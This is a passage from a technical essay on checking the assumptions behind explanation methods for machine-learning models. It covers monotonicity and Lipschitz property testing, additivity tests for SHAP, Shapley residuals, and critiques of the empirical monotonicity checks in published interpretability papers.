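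The formula requires independent checks, and many masks of the same image are not independent. Suppose a rule fails at every mask for 5% of images and never fails for the rest. A tester who tries 30 masks on each of ten images will see no failures 60% of the time, because the rule will hold on all ten images. Trying one mask on each of 300 images would miss the problem only about twice in ten million times.

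*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticises the use of such limits on Bayesian grounds. It recommends using whatever is already known about the event, and warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in later calculations. For example, a bank that multiplies the 1% limit by a million applications and budgets for 10,000 misleading explanations has mistaken a limit for an estimate, since the true number might be zero.

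### From local violations to global distance

A violation rate is measured over pairs of masks, but the theorems require the whole function to be monotone. A low rate does not by itself show how close the function is to being monotone. Property testing, a branch of theoretical computer science, relates the rate to that closeness.

*Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1999), the original work on monotonicity, covers functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of $n$ bits. For a network, the string can be a mask over features, and the function is 1 if the prediction stays the same under the mask and 0 if it changes. The function is monotone if restoring a feature never turns a 1 into a 0. It is $\varepsilon$-far from monotone if every monotone function disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the masks.

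The test by Goldreich and colleagues picks a random mask and a random feature, flips that feature between hidden and restored, and compares the function's two values. It rejects the function if it finds a violation and otherwise repeats, up to a number of times proportional to $n/\varepsilon$. A monotone function always passes. They showed that a function far from monotone will probably fail by proving that if a function's distance from the nearest monotone function is $\varepsilon$, then the share $\delta$ of neighbouring pairs that violate monotonicity is at least $\varepsilon/n$.

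The proof makes the function monotone one feature at a time. Wherever restoring the first feature turns a 1 into a 0, we swap the two values, then we do the same for each remaining feature in turn. Swapping along one feature never increases the number of violations along another, so a feature with no violations stays that way, and the function is monotone after $n$ rounds. There are $n2^{n-1}$ neighbouring pairs, so the procedure needs at most $\delta n2^{n-1}$ swaps. Each swap changes two values, so at most $\delta n2^n$ values change. Making the function monotone requires changing at least $\varepsilon 2^n$ values, so $\delta\ge\varepsilon/n$.

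This can be combined with the $3/n$ rule. If an image is divided into 20 regions and 6,000 random pairs show no violation, the violation rate is probably below 3/6,000, or 0.05%. Multiplying by 20, the number of regions, gives 95% confidence that the function is within 1% of a monotone one.

The factor of 20 can matter a great deal. For example, a classifier might recognise a dog whenever a watermark in one region is hidden, and never when the watermark is visible. Only one pair in 20 involves the watermark, so the violation rate is 5%. But a value in each of those pairs would have to change to make the function monotone, which amounts to half of all its values.

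Goldreich and colleagues also showed how much it helps to choose the test's queries, which economists usually cannot do. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a test limited to random examples needs on the order of $\sqrt{2^n/\varepsilon}$ of them. For 40 features and $\varepsilon=0.001$, that is tens of millions of examples, compared with 120,000 pairs when the queries are chosen. Only a pair in which one mask contains all the features of the other can reveal a violation, and random masks rarely form such pairs.

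One motivation for this work was to check a theorem's premise. Dana Angluin had devised an algorithm that learns an unknown concept efficiently if the concept is monotone. Goldreich and colleagues suggested running their monotonicity test first, because it could take much less effort than running the learning algorithm without knowing whether the concept is monotone.

A value function outputs a score instead of a 0 or 1, so the swapping argument no longer works. *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) proves that a number of checks proportional to $n/\varepsilon$ is still enough, whereas the best earlier guarantee could grow with $n^2$. The proof covers every property that requires the change in score from restoring one feature to lie between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Monotonicity requires the change to be at least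 zero. A Lipschitz constant of at most $c$ requires that restoring one feature never move the score by more than $c$ in either direction, so the range is from $-c$ to $c$.

Jha and Raskhodnikova introduced the Lipschitz version of the problem. Their test first samples some values to see whether they are too far apart for a Lipschitz function, then checks random neighbouring pairs. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri improved the test's guarantee and extended it to features with $k$ levels, such as the brightness of a pixel. The number of queries grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Faster tests of monotonicity exist for functions with only two values. *Improved Monotonicity Testers via Hypercube Embeddings* (2022) traces how researchers reduced the dependence on $n$ to roughly $\sqrt n$.

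These guarantees give every mask equal weight, which is a poor fit for some interpretability theorems. With 40 features, fewer than one mask in a million keeps five features or fewer. A function could violate monotonicity at all of those masks and still be very close to monotone overall. Someone looking for a short sufficient explanation needs the assumption to hold at exactly those masks, and should sample masks of that size instead. The distance also ignores the size of a violation, so a fall in the score from 0.900 to 0.899 counts as much as a fall to 0.1. A test can easily record the sizes along with the violations.

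### A Hausman-style test of additivity

Hausman's comparison of two estimates suggests a test of additivity, on which the recovery theorem for SHAP depends. (The test described here is an original construction, not a published procedure, and it has no track record on real networks.)

A value function $v$ can be used to score feature $i$ in at least three ways. Leave-one-out hides the feature while all the others are present, as occlusion does. Add-one-in reveals the feature while all the others are hidden. The Shapley value averages the feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be revealed. If effects are additive, a feature contributes the same amount whatever else is present, so the three scores are equal, and a difference between any two of them refutes additivity.

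Suppose the score is 0.1 with both features hidden, 0.2 with either feature visible alone and 0.9 with both visible. The effects of the two features do not add, so attribution methods disagree about feature 1. Leave-one-out gives it $0.9-0.2=0.7$, add-one-in gives it $0.2-0.1=0.1$, and the Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.4.

To see what the gaps measure, split the value function into interaction terms:

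$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}m(T).$$

The term $m(T)$ is the part of the score that appears only once every feature in $T$ is present. In the example, $m(\{1,2\})=0.9-0.2-0.2+0.1=0.6$. Add-one-in captures only the feature's own term, $m(\{i\})$. Leave-one-out captures every term that involves the feature, because hiding it removes them all. The Shapley value captures an equal share of each term, by the rule that Bordt and von Luxburg derived. Subtracting the Shapley value $\Phi_i$ from the leave-one-out score $L_i$ gives

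$$L_i-\Phi_i=\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ge 2}\left(1-\frac{1}{|T|}\right)m(T).$$

The gap is half of every pairwise interaction that involves the feature, plus two thirds of every three-way interaction, and so on. In the example it is half of 0.6, or 0.3, which matches $0.7-0.4$.

The formula also shows that leave-one-out and Shapley scores can agree even when features interact, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. For example, suppose a model has three features and scores 0 when all are hidden, 0.1 with any single feature, 0.4 with any pair and 0.6 with all three. Leave-one-out gives each feature $0.6-0.4=0.2$. The Shapley values must add up to 0.6 and are equal by symmetry, so they are also 0.2, even though a pair is worth four times as much as a single feature. Each pairwise interaction is 0.2 and the three-way interaction is −0.3, so the gap is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.2)-\tfrac23(0.3)=0$.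 Add-one-in gives each feature 0.1, so comparing it with either score reveals the interactions.

With three features, if the leave-one-out, add-one-in and Shapley scores agree for every feature, all the interactions are zero. With four features, the scores can all agree even when the features interact. Suppose any single feature is worth 0.1, any two or three together are worth 0.3, and all four are worth 0.4. All three scores give each feature 0.1, but the second feature to arrive always adds 0.2 and the third adds nothing.

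A more direct check is to choose two features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ containing neither, and compute

$$v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S).$$

This is how much the presence of $j$ changes the contribution of $i$. The value function is additive if and only if the result is zero for every choice of $i$, $j$ and $S$. In the four-feature example it is never zero, so a single check shows that the function is not additive. If a tester draws the choices at random and every result is zero, the $3/n$ rule applies.

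Comparing scores is still a good first step because it can take very little compute. Leave-one-out and add-one-in together require only $2d+2$ evaluations of the value function for $d$ features, or 2,002 for a thousand features. Shapley values require many more. Tools usually estimate them from a sample of feature orders, but sampling adds no error for an additive function, because each feature contributes the same amount in every order.

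Software estimates an interventional value function by filling in the hidden features from a sample of customers. If it draws new customers for each mask, even an additive model's scores will differ slightly by chance. Using the same customers for every mask removes this noise, so any remaining difference beyond rounding error refutes additivity.

The result also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a model's log-odds are −3 with both features hidden, and each feature adds 2. The model is additive in log-odds, but its probabilities are 0.05 with no features, 0.27 with one and 0.73 with both. On the probability scale, add-one-in therefore gives each feature an effect of 0.22, while leave-one-out gives 0.46. As with the house prices in the RESET example, an assumption that fails on one scale can hold on another.

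The analogy with Hausman's test is incomplete because none of the three scores is a correct fallback when the assumption fails. Hausman's robust estimator remains right in that case, so an economist who rejects the assumption knows which estimate to keep. If effects do not add, the three scores measure different properties of the model, and a user has to decide which property matters.

### Shapley residuals

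In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) propose a measure without these blind spots. For each feature, they list its contribution at every mask and look for a function that changes by those amounts when that feature is added and stays constant when any other feature is added. Such a function exists if the features' effects are additive. Otherwise, they use least squares to find the closest function, and the residual is the part of the contributions it doesn't fit. The fitted function's total change from no features to all features is the feature's Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues show that the residuals of all features are zero if and only if the value function is additive.

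They illustrate this with the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $x_1+2x_2x_3$, where the features are independent with mean zero. At the input $(1,1,1)$, both models output 3 and every Shapley value is 1. The residuals are all zero for the first model. For the second, $x_2$ and $x_3$ have nonzero residuals while $x_1$ does not, so the residuals also show which features interact. (The cheap comparison detects this case too: for $x_2$, leave-one-out gives 2 and add-one-in gives 0.)

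Kumar and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. On average, the tree put the probability of occupancy at 0.24. Fixing the light level at 320 raised this to 0.40, but once the hour was known to be ten, the same light level lowered it from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of +0.16 and −0.24, which is only −0.04, so a reader might conclude that light hardly mattered. The ratio of the residual's length to the length of the list of contributions is 0.69. With two features, the maximum ratio is 0.71, which occurs when the two contributions cancel exactly.

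With the observational value function, a nonzero residual can come from correlations in the data as well as from feature interactions in the model. For the additive model $x_1+3x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, Kumar and colleagues found residuals of twice the correlation between the features. The interventional residuals of an additive model are zero whatever the correlation, so computing both versions helps to separate a failure of the model assumption from a failure of the data assumption.

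The calculation needs the score at every mask, which takes so much compute that Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features. They also leave open whether seeing the residuals would help people make better decisions.

Language models need methods that scale further, because each word of a prompt can be a feature. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), an earlier framework for interaction scores could not handle more than about 20 features, while the SPEX algorithm can handle about 1,000. SPEX is faster because it searches for a small number of important terms. *SPEX* (2025) uses Fourier coefficients instead of the terms $m(T)$, because errors in the scores can build up in $m(T)$. For an interaction among ten features, $m(T)$ combines 1,024 scores, so independent errors of equal size produce an error 32 times as large.

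Such an algorithm can find a counterexample even if a model has too many interactions for it to recover. As in the search by Sharma and Wehrheim, the algorithm only has to propose a candidate. If it proposes that two words interact, four evaluations of the value function can confirm the interaction.

### Extra terms and extra removal operators

One can adapt RESET to LIME by adding terms to the linear model that LIME fits around an input and checking whether the fit improves. RESET usually adds powers of the fitted values, but these can miss interactions, so it is better to add products of features, such as $x_2x_3$.

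This test is more conclusive on networks because their outputs contain no noise. A wage regression normally fits imperfectly, since pay depends on many things that nobody measured. But if a linear model fits a network's outputs imperfectly, the network is not linear over that neighbourhood. If adding product terms makes the fit much better, interactions account for part of the nonlinearity.

How well the linear model fits depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For $x_1+2x_2x_3$ around $(1,1,1)$, if the variants come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ in each feature, the linear model explains a share $R^2=9/(9+4s^2)$ of the variance. This is 69% for $s=1$, 90% for $s=0.5$ and 99.6% for $s=0.1$. Adding an $x_2x_3$ term raises the share to 100% in every case. Almost any smooth model will pass a test of linearity that uses only a tiny neighbourhood.

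*GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) makes this dependence part of the explanation. The method repeatedly splits the input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each one. It stops splitting a box when $R^2$ exceeds 0.95, an empirically chosen threshold, or when the box contains too few points. The size of the box shows the user how far the linear explanation extends. In the example above, a neighbourhood with $s=0.1$ would meet the threshold and one with $s=0.5$ would not.

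A good fit can mislead when there are many possible products, because a regression with almost as many terms as observations will fit well whether or not the products matter. LIME generates 5,000 variants for each explanation, as Visani and colleagues note. Twenty features have only 190 pairwise products, but 100 features have 4,950. Fitting the larger model on some variants and measuring its accuracy on others avoids this problem and requires only more queries.

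A second removal operator plays the role of a spare instrument, although the two operators need not give equal scores even if the model is additive. Sarpong and Commey describe a single-reference value function, which replaces every hidden feature with a fixed value, such as zero. In an additive model where $g_i$ is the curve for feature $i$, using zero gives that feature a score of $g_i(x_i)-g_i(0)$. The interventional score from the recovery theorem is $g_i(x_i)-\mathbb{E}[g_i(X_i)]$. The difference between the two scores does not depend on the input, so additivity implies that, for each feature, the difference is the same for every applicant.

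Suppose the interventional scores for debt are −0.10 for one applicant and +0.05 for another. If replacing hidden features with zero gives −0.25 and −0.10, the two methods differ by 0.15 for both applicants, as additivity requires. If it gives −0.02 for the second applicant instead, the difference for that applicant is only 0.07, so the model cannot be additive. This test does not work for blurring, because the replacement then depends on the input.

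Two removal operators can be too similar to produce different scores. For example, developers often rescale features so that each has an average of zero. Replacing a hidden feature with zero is then the same as replacing it with its average, so both operators give the same scores for any model.

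## Does hiding part of an input always lower a model's confidence?

Hiding part of an input can raise a model's confidence, because some evidence counts against the prediction. In the loan example, hiding the applicant's debts raised the predicted chance of repayment from 0.6 to 0.7.

Several explanation methods still rely on some version of the idea that a model becomes more confident when it is given more information. Researchers call this idea monotonicity, but they use the name for at least four different properties, so testing one does not test the others.

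### Four versions of the assumption

The strictest version is about the value function $v(S)$. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a value function monotone if restoring a feature never lowers it:

$$v(S\cup\{i\})\ge v(S)\quad\text{for every set }S\text{ and every feature }i.$$

This property guarantees that a simple greedy search finds a sufficient explanation with no unnecessary features. The search starts with all the features and drops them one at a time as long as the score stays above a threshold.

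In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search for the region of a given area, such as 10% of an image, that gives the highest class score when everything else is blurred. They hypothesize only that this best score rises with the area. They don't derive a theorem from this hypothesis, but it would help them find the smallest region that scores as high as the whole image. If the hypothesis is true and the best 10% of the image scores too low, every smaller region will too, so there is no need to try 7%.

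A third version, about which features are best, comes from work on insertion curves, which researchers use to judge a ranking of features. An insertion curve starts with every feature hidden, restores them in order of importance and records the score after each step. The area under the curve is the average of these scores, so a ranking does well if the score rises early. A deletion curve starts from the complete input and hides features.

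*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines the deletion curve by hiding the least important features first and recording how much of the score is lost. (Many researchers hide the most important features first and look for a fast drop, which tests the ranking on different inputs.) If the insertion and deletion curves use the same removal operator, they pass through the same inputs in opposite directions, and their areas add up to about 1. Researchers usually blur hidden pixels for insertion and set them to zero for deletion, then subtract the deletion area from the insertion area to get a measure called faithfulness.

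Møller and colleagues use "monotonicity" to mean that the best set of $n$ features is always contained in the best set of $n+1$. If this holds, a single ranking can list the best $n$ features first for every $n$. That ranking has the highest possible score at every step, so it also has the largest area under the insertion curve. Maximising that area then finds the best set of every size without a separate search for each.

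The fourth version is about predictions instead of scores, and concepts instead of pixels. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) split a vision model into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector of activations, and a head, which turns the vector into a prediction. They represent each concept, such as "harbour", by a direction in the space of activations, and erase a concept by removing the vector's component in that direction. They want small sets of concepts that are enough to keep the prediction the same, whichever of the other concepts they erase.

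If an explanation keeps ten of 300 concepts, there are $2^{290}$ combinations of the others, too many to check directly. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that if the head makes the original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring one of them never changes it. They then need only one run of the head, with all the other concepts erased, because every other combination can be reached from that one by restoring concepts one at a time.

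### Which version implies which

If restoring a feature never lowers the score, the best score can't fall as the set size increases, because adding any feature to the best set of one size gives a set of the next size that scores at least as high. So the strict version implies the version of Fong and colleagues. Neither version implies that the best sets are nested.

Suppose a model has three features and scores 0 when all are hidden. Feature 1 alone scores 0.5, and features 2 and 3 score 0.3 each. Features 1 and 2 together score 0.6, as do 1 and 3, but 2 and 3 together score 0.9. All three score 1. Restoring a feature always raises the score, so the best possible score rises with the number of features shown. But the best pair, features 2 and 3, doesn't include the best single feature, feature 1.

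| Order of restoring | One feature | Two features | Three features | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Best set of each size | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 2, 1 have the largest area under the insertion curve, and they tie because features 2 and 3 are interchangeable. However, the first feature in each of these orders is not the most informative feature on its own.

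The converse is also false, since the best score can fall even when the best sets are nested. In an additive model, the best $n$ features are the $n$ with the largest effects, so the best sets are always nested. But suppose an applicant's score starts at 0.5, income adds 0.2, age adds nothing and debt subtracts 0.1. The best score is then 0.7 with one feature, 0.7 with two and 0.6 with all three. The additivity that SHAP's recovery theorem requires therefore guarantees nested sets but none of the other versions.

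When there are more than two classes, restoring a feature can also raise the score of the predicted class and still change the prediction. For example, the probability of "dog" might rise from 0.40 to 0.45 while the probability of "wolf" rises from 0.30 to 0.50, so the model switches from predicting "dog" to predicting "wolf".

### Best regions of ImageNet photographs

Fong and colleagues tested their hypothesis on the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their default model was VGG16, a standard image classifier. For each image, they searched for the highest-scoring region at each of six sizes, covering 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. They compared only sizes below the smallest one that scored at least as high as the whole image. The best score rose with size for 98.45% of the images. If they used all 50,000 validation images, the pattern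 failed for about 775.

The test had little power for several reasons, so this result is weaker support than it appears. One reason is that many images may have involved hardly any comparisons. If 5% or 10% of an image is enough to match the full score, there are fewer than two smaller areas, so there is nothing to compare and the image passes automatically. If 20% is enough, there is one comparison, between 5% and 10%. Fong and colleagues describe their regions as fairly well localised in most cases, so small areas were probably often enough. If half of the images passed automatically, the failure rate among the rest would be 3.1% instead of 1.55%.

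The restriction to small areas also excludes the range where the hypothesis is almost certain to fail. By definition, the best region at the stopping area scores at least as high as the whole image. If it scores any higher, the best score must fall again at larger areas, because at 100% it equals the whole image's score. In one of the paper's examples, a region covering about 15% of a photograph scores higher than the complete photograph. So the 98.45% figure supports the claim that the best score rises until it reaches the original score, but it doesn't apply to larger areas.

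The strict version could also fail badly without affecting this test, because a best region needs only one way to grow without lowering the score, and the search can choose it. For example, the classifier from the previous section recognises a dog only when a watermark is hidden, and half of its values would have to change to make it monotone. But with 20 regions, the best mask of every size up to 19 leaves the watermark hidden, so the best score doesn't fall until the whole image is visible.

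Failures are also hard to interpret. Fong and colleagues found each region by gradient-based optimisation, which may miss the best one. An image could fail because the search did worse at 10% than at 5%, or pass because the search missed an excellent small region.

Finally, the test used the class score before the softmax, the step that converts the scores of all classes into probabilities. This score can rise while the model's confidence in the ordinary sense, the probability of the class, falls. For example, if there are two classes and the score for "dog" rises from 8 to 9 while the score for "wolf" rises from 7 to 10, the probability of "dog" falls from 73% to 27%.

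### Restoring concepts one at a time

The test by Canizales and colleagues is closer to what their theorem requires. For each of five models, they chose one class that the model recognised correctly and one kind of mistake that it made. For each of these ten behaviours, they took the 50 explanations that applied to the most images, and five random images for each explanation. They began with only the explanation's concepts present, restored ten random concepts one at a time, and checked after each step whether the head still made the original prediction, for a total of 2,500 checks per behaviour.

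They also ran the test in reverse. A contrastive explanation is a set of concepts whose erasure changes the prediction. If the head is monotone, erasing more concepts should never restore the original prediction.

| Model and images | Behaviour | Prediction held as concepts were restored | Prediction stayed changed as more were erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, objects and animals | Deer recognised | 87.8% | 88.8% |
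| CLIP, objects and animals | Horse taken for a car | too few images | 92.3% |
| ResNet18, objects and animals | Car recognised | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| ResNet18, objects and animals | Truck not recognised | 65.5% | 93.9% |
| ResNet18, satellite | Annual crop recognised | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| ResNet18, satellite | River taken for annual crop | 52.5% | 90.0% |
| VGG19, objects and animals | Cat recognised | 75.3% | 75.8% |
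| VGG19, objects and animals | Deer taken for a car | too few images | 83.4% |
| VGG19, satellite | Annual crop recognised | 98.9% | 78.6% |
| VGG19, satellite | Lake taken for pasture | 99.1% | 79.6% |

Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that none of the behaviours is perfectly monotone, but argue that the prediction still holds for the "great majority" of combinations near the explanation. The table supports this for three of the eight behaviours with a result in the first column of percentages. For the other five, between a quarter and a half of the checks failed. More than half of the checks passed for every behaviour, though only just for the river images, and the average pass rate over all eight is 78%.

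The plus-or-minus values in the published figures, such as 52.52 ± 0.49, are standard deviations of individual results, scored 0 for failure and 1 for success, so they don't mean that the percentages are precise to half a point. When about half the results are successes, this standard deviation is about 0.5, whatever the sample size. If all 2,500 checks were independent, the standard error of the average would be about one percentage point. But the ten checks in a sequence share an image and an explanation, and each includes all the concepts restored before it. If each sequence counted as only one observation, the standard error would be about three points.

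Because the concepts accumulate, a failure rate of 47.5% doesn't mean that 47.5% of concepts undo the prediction. That rate could arise if each restored concept had about a 12% chance of permanently undoing the prediction, or if the first concept undid it in 47.5% of the sequences and the others had no effect. Distinguishing these cases requires the results after each step, not just their average.

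A sufficient set of concepts must preserve the prediction whichever other concepts are present, so a single failed check proves that the set was not sufficient for that image. The share of sequences with at least one failure is at least as large as the share of failed checks. For the river images, at least 47% of the tested pairs of explanation and image were therefore wrong by the paper's definition, although all of them had passed the shortcut that monotonicity is supposed to justify. For the correctly recognised cars, at least 28% were wrong.

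Canizales and colleagues defend their choice to restore only a few concepts. A combination chosen uniformly at random would restore about half of the erased concepts, or 145 out of 290. The resulting vector would be so close to the original that the head would usually make the original prediction, whether or not the head is monotone. They expect most violations near the starting point, where the vector has changed most, and regard their violation rates as conservative.

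This is a good reason not to sample uniformly, but it is an expectation, and the test has no results for 20, 50 or 100 restored concepts to check it against. The reverse test starts near the original vector, because contrastive explanations usually erase only a few concepts, and it still found failures in 6% to 28% of checks. Those failures do not invalidate the contrastive explanations, because Canizales and colleagues prove that minimal ones do not need the assumption. The sample also favours the explanations that apply to the most images, which may be unusually robust, and it covers only one of the paper's three erasure methods.

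### Monotone on average

A proof gives part of the answer for the strict version. Bassan and colleagues define the value of a set of features as the probability that the model's prediction stays the same when those features keep their values and the rest are drawn from the data distribution. The local value is this probability for one input, and the global value is its average over all inputs. They prove that the global value function is monotone for every classifier and every data distribution. Earlier work had established that the local value function is not monotone in general.

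Hiding part of an input can raise a model's confidence. Suppose a model approves a couple's loan only if both partners are self-employed or neither is, and one person in ten is self-employed, independently of their partner. Consider a couple who are both self-employed, so the model approves their loan. With both occupations hidden, the probability of approval is that of a random couple, $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. Revealing that the first partner is self-employed lowers it to 0.10, because the model then approves only if the second is too. Revealing both occupations raises it to 1.

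For the global value, take all the cases that share the kept features, and let $p$ be the share of them that the model approves. A random case from this group is approved with probability $p$, and it then has the same outcome as a share $p$ of the group. It is refused with probability $1-p$, and then agrees with a share $1-p$. The average agreement is

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

Revealing one more yes-or-no feature splits the group into two parts. If they contain shares $w$ and $1-w$ of the cases, and the model approves shares $p_1$ and $p_0$ of them, the average agreement increases by

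$$2w(1-w)(p_1-p_0)^2,$$

which can't be negative. In the example, the global value with nothing revealed is $0.82^2+0.18^2=0.705$. Revealing the first partner's occupation splits the couples into parts of 90% and 10%, with approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so the value rises by $2\times0.9\times0.1\times0.8^2=0.115$ to 0.82. The confident majority, couples whose first partner is not self-employed, outweighs the couples for whom the new fact was misleading. Bassan and colleagues extend the argument to any number of classes and to continuous features.

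Greedy search relies on the value function being monotone. The search stops when dropping any single remaining feature would take the value below the threshold. If the function is monotone, dropping more features can't raise the value, so no smaller subset of those features would pass. For the self-employed couple, suppose the threshold is 0.8. The search starts with both occupations and stops there, because dropping either one reduces the value to 0.10. It reports both occupations as the explanation, even though the empty set, with a value of 0.82, would have passed.

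In the local setting, no efficient method can always avoid this problem unless P = NP. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a sufficient explanation with no superfluous features, for a single prediction and a probability threshold, is NP-hard even for decision trees. In the global setting, greedy search solves the problem in polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including neural networks, if a fixed dataset serves as the data distribution. A bank could therefore find out efficiently which features its model relies on overall, but an applicant usually wants to know about one decision. (With a threshold of 100%, the local problem is monotone too, because a set that guarantees the prediction still guarantees it after we add features. Canizales and colleagues use this absolute definition, so they need their assumption only for the shortcut that checks it.)

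Finding the shortest explanation is harder than finding one with no superfluous features. Bassan and colleagues show that a greedy search that adds features instead of dropping them finds a global explanation whose length is within a bounded factor of the shortest. For sufficient explanations, their proof needs the value function to be supermodular, meaning that a feature's contribution never shrinks as other features join the set. They derive supermodularity from the assumption that the features are independent, and give an example where it fails without independence. In the example, the model outputs $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with $x_1$. Revealing $x_2$ first raises the value by 0.08, because it helps to guess $x_1$, but revealing it after $x_1$ adds nothing.

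The monotonicity proof allows dependent features but requires the observational value function, which fills in hidden features from cases that share the kept ones. Suppose an application form asks for income twice, and a model accepts applicants whose two answers match and refuses the rest. In the data, the answers always match, and half of the applicants have a high income and half a low one. With both answers hidden, the interventional value function draws complete forms from the data, and the model accepts all of them, so the global value is 1. If the function keeps the first answer and draws the second from the whole population, the answers differ half the time and the value falls to 0.5. Many explanation tools use interventional value functions, so even the global guarantee can fail for them.

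### A ranking that has to serve every size

Møller and colleagues concede that monotonicity, by which they mean that the best sets are nested, is "arguably unrealistic" for many real models, but they say their method, Ra-NEM, does not need it in practice. Ra-NEM trains a second network to rank the pixels of an image. At each training step it draws a random number $n$, keeps the top $n$ pixels, and adjusts the ranking so that the classifier gives its original prediction a higher probability. The selected pixels should therefore preserve the prediction reasonably well for any $n$, whether or not the best sets are nested.

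The reply is a sound defence of the method. In the three-feature example, the order 2, 3, 1 is a sensible compromise, with an average score of 0.73 against 0.80 for separately chosen sets. But the user loses the guarantee for a particular size. Someone who wants a single feature gets a score of 0.3 when 0.5 was available.

Møller and colleagues also go too far in arguing that every method which gives one importance map per input implicitly assumes monotonicity, since otherwise it would have to give a different map for each $n$. The Shapley values in the three-feature example are 0.30 for feature 1 and 0.35 for each of the others. These are correct averages over all the orders of restoring features, and their definition does not involve best sets. Readers make the assumption only when they take the top $n$ features on the map to be the best $n$.

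The experiments compare Ra-NEM with other methods on four image classifiers and don't test whether the best sets are nested. A high faithfulness score doesn't show whether they are, because some ranking has the largest area in either case. A direct test would compare the last two rows of the three-feature table on real inputs, which give the average score of the best single ranking and the average score of the best set of each size. The gap between them is zero when the best sets are nested, and otherwise it measures how much the average score drops when one ranking is used for every size. For an image divided into 20 regions, scoring every mask gives both averages exactly.

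The theorem's second condition is that the ranking maximises the area. Ra-NEM had the highest average faithfulness of the nine methods compared, at 0.494, but on VGG16 it came fifth, 0.139 behind RISE, a method that averages over random masks. Its rankings for VGG16 were therefore often not the best available. The theorem would not apply to those rankings even if the best sets were perfectly nested.

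### What replaces the hidden part

These tests all evaluate a model together with a removal operator, and changing the operator can change the result. Suppose a model's score falls by 0.01 for every thousand dollars of debt, the average debt is 10,000 dollars, and an applicant owes 5,000. If the operator replaces a hidden debt with zero, restoring the true figure lowers the score by 0.05, which violates monotonicity. If the operator uses the average debt instead, restoring the true figure raises the score by 0.05.

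Møller and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for faithfulness scores on ConvNeXt, an image classifier.

| Hidden pixels replaced by | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| A blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The three methods rank in the same order in every row, which is reassuring for choosing between them. But Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with a blur. A monotonicity test depends on whether individual scores rise or fall, so we have no reason to expect its result to be as stable as the ranking.

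Masked inputs are also often unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with black patches contains artificial sharp edges, and a classifier may react to these edges as well as to the missing content. Fong and colleagues note that an unrestricted search for influential masks tends to find pathological ones, which exploit quirks of the network as adversarial examples do. They therefore allow only masks with smooth edges, and they blur the hidden pixels instead of blacking them out. This makes the inputs more natural, but a blurred region still shows rough colours and shapes, so the network still receives some of the evidence the test is supposed to hide.

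Erasing concepts has similar problems. Canizales and colleagues erase concepts in the activation space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together, then translate the result back into the activations of the model they want to explain. As a check, they trained separate linear detectors for a few concepts. In one example, the detector for "wheels" gave 0.92 before they erased that concept and 0.79 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means present and 0 absent. Erasing "ears" also lowered the "wheels" reading, to 0.84. When they translated back using another method, which they rejected, erasing "wheels" raised the reading to 10.6. Erasure worked much better for "wings" in a ResNet18 model, where the reading fell from 0.18 to −0.27.

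One of the erasure methods Canizales and colleagues used, SpLiCE, changes the activations even when it has nothing to erase, because it first rebuilds them from a small number of concepts. In the VGG19 models, this rebuilding alone often changed the prediction, so they did not use SpLiCE for those models.

How much an unrealistic input matters depends on the claim. The theorem of Canizales and colleagues is about vectors with erased concepts, so a violation on such a vector refutes its assumption even if the vector is unrealistic. But if the claim is that the network accumulates evidence from natural images, the removal operator could have caused the violation. A pass is also ambiguous, because if erasure leaves most of "wheels" in place, restoring it can hardly undo a prediction. Repeating the test with several operators helps separate these cases, since a violation that appears with zeros,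 blur and noise is less likely to be a side effect of any one of them.

Monotonicity can fail even with more realistic replacements. In the example of the self-employed couple, the operator fills in the missing occupation with one that occurs alongside the known one, so every input is a couple the bank might meet. Revealing the first partner's occupation still lowers the probability of approval from 0.82 to 0.10.

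## Are networks smooth enough for theorems about stable explanations?

Monotonicity is about whether restoring a feature raises or lowers a model's score. Theorems that guarantee stability, meaning that two nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations, depend on how far the score can move. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two demographically similar patients with the same symptoms and diagnosis. A clinician would expect the model to have relied on similar factors for both.

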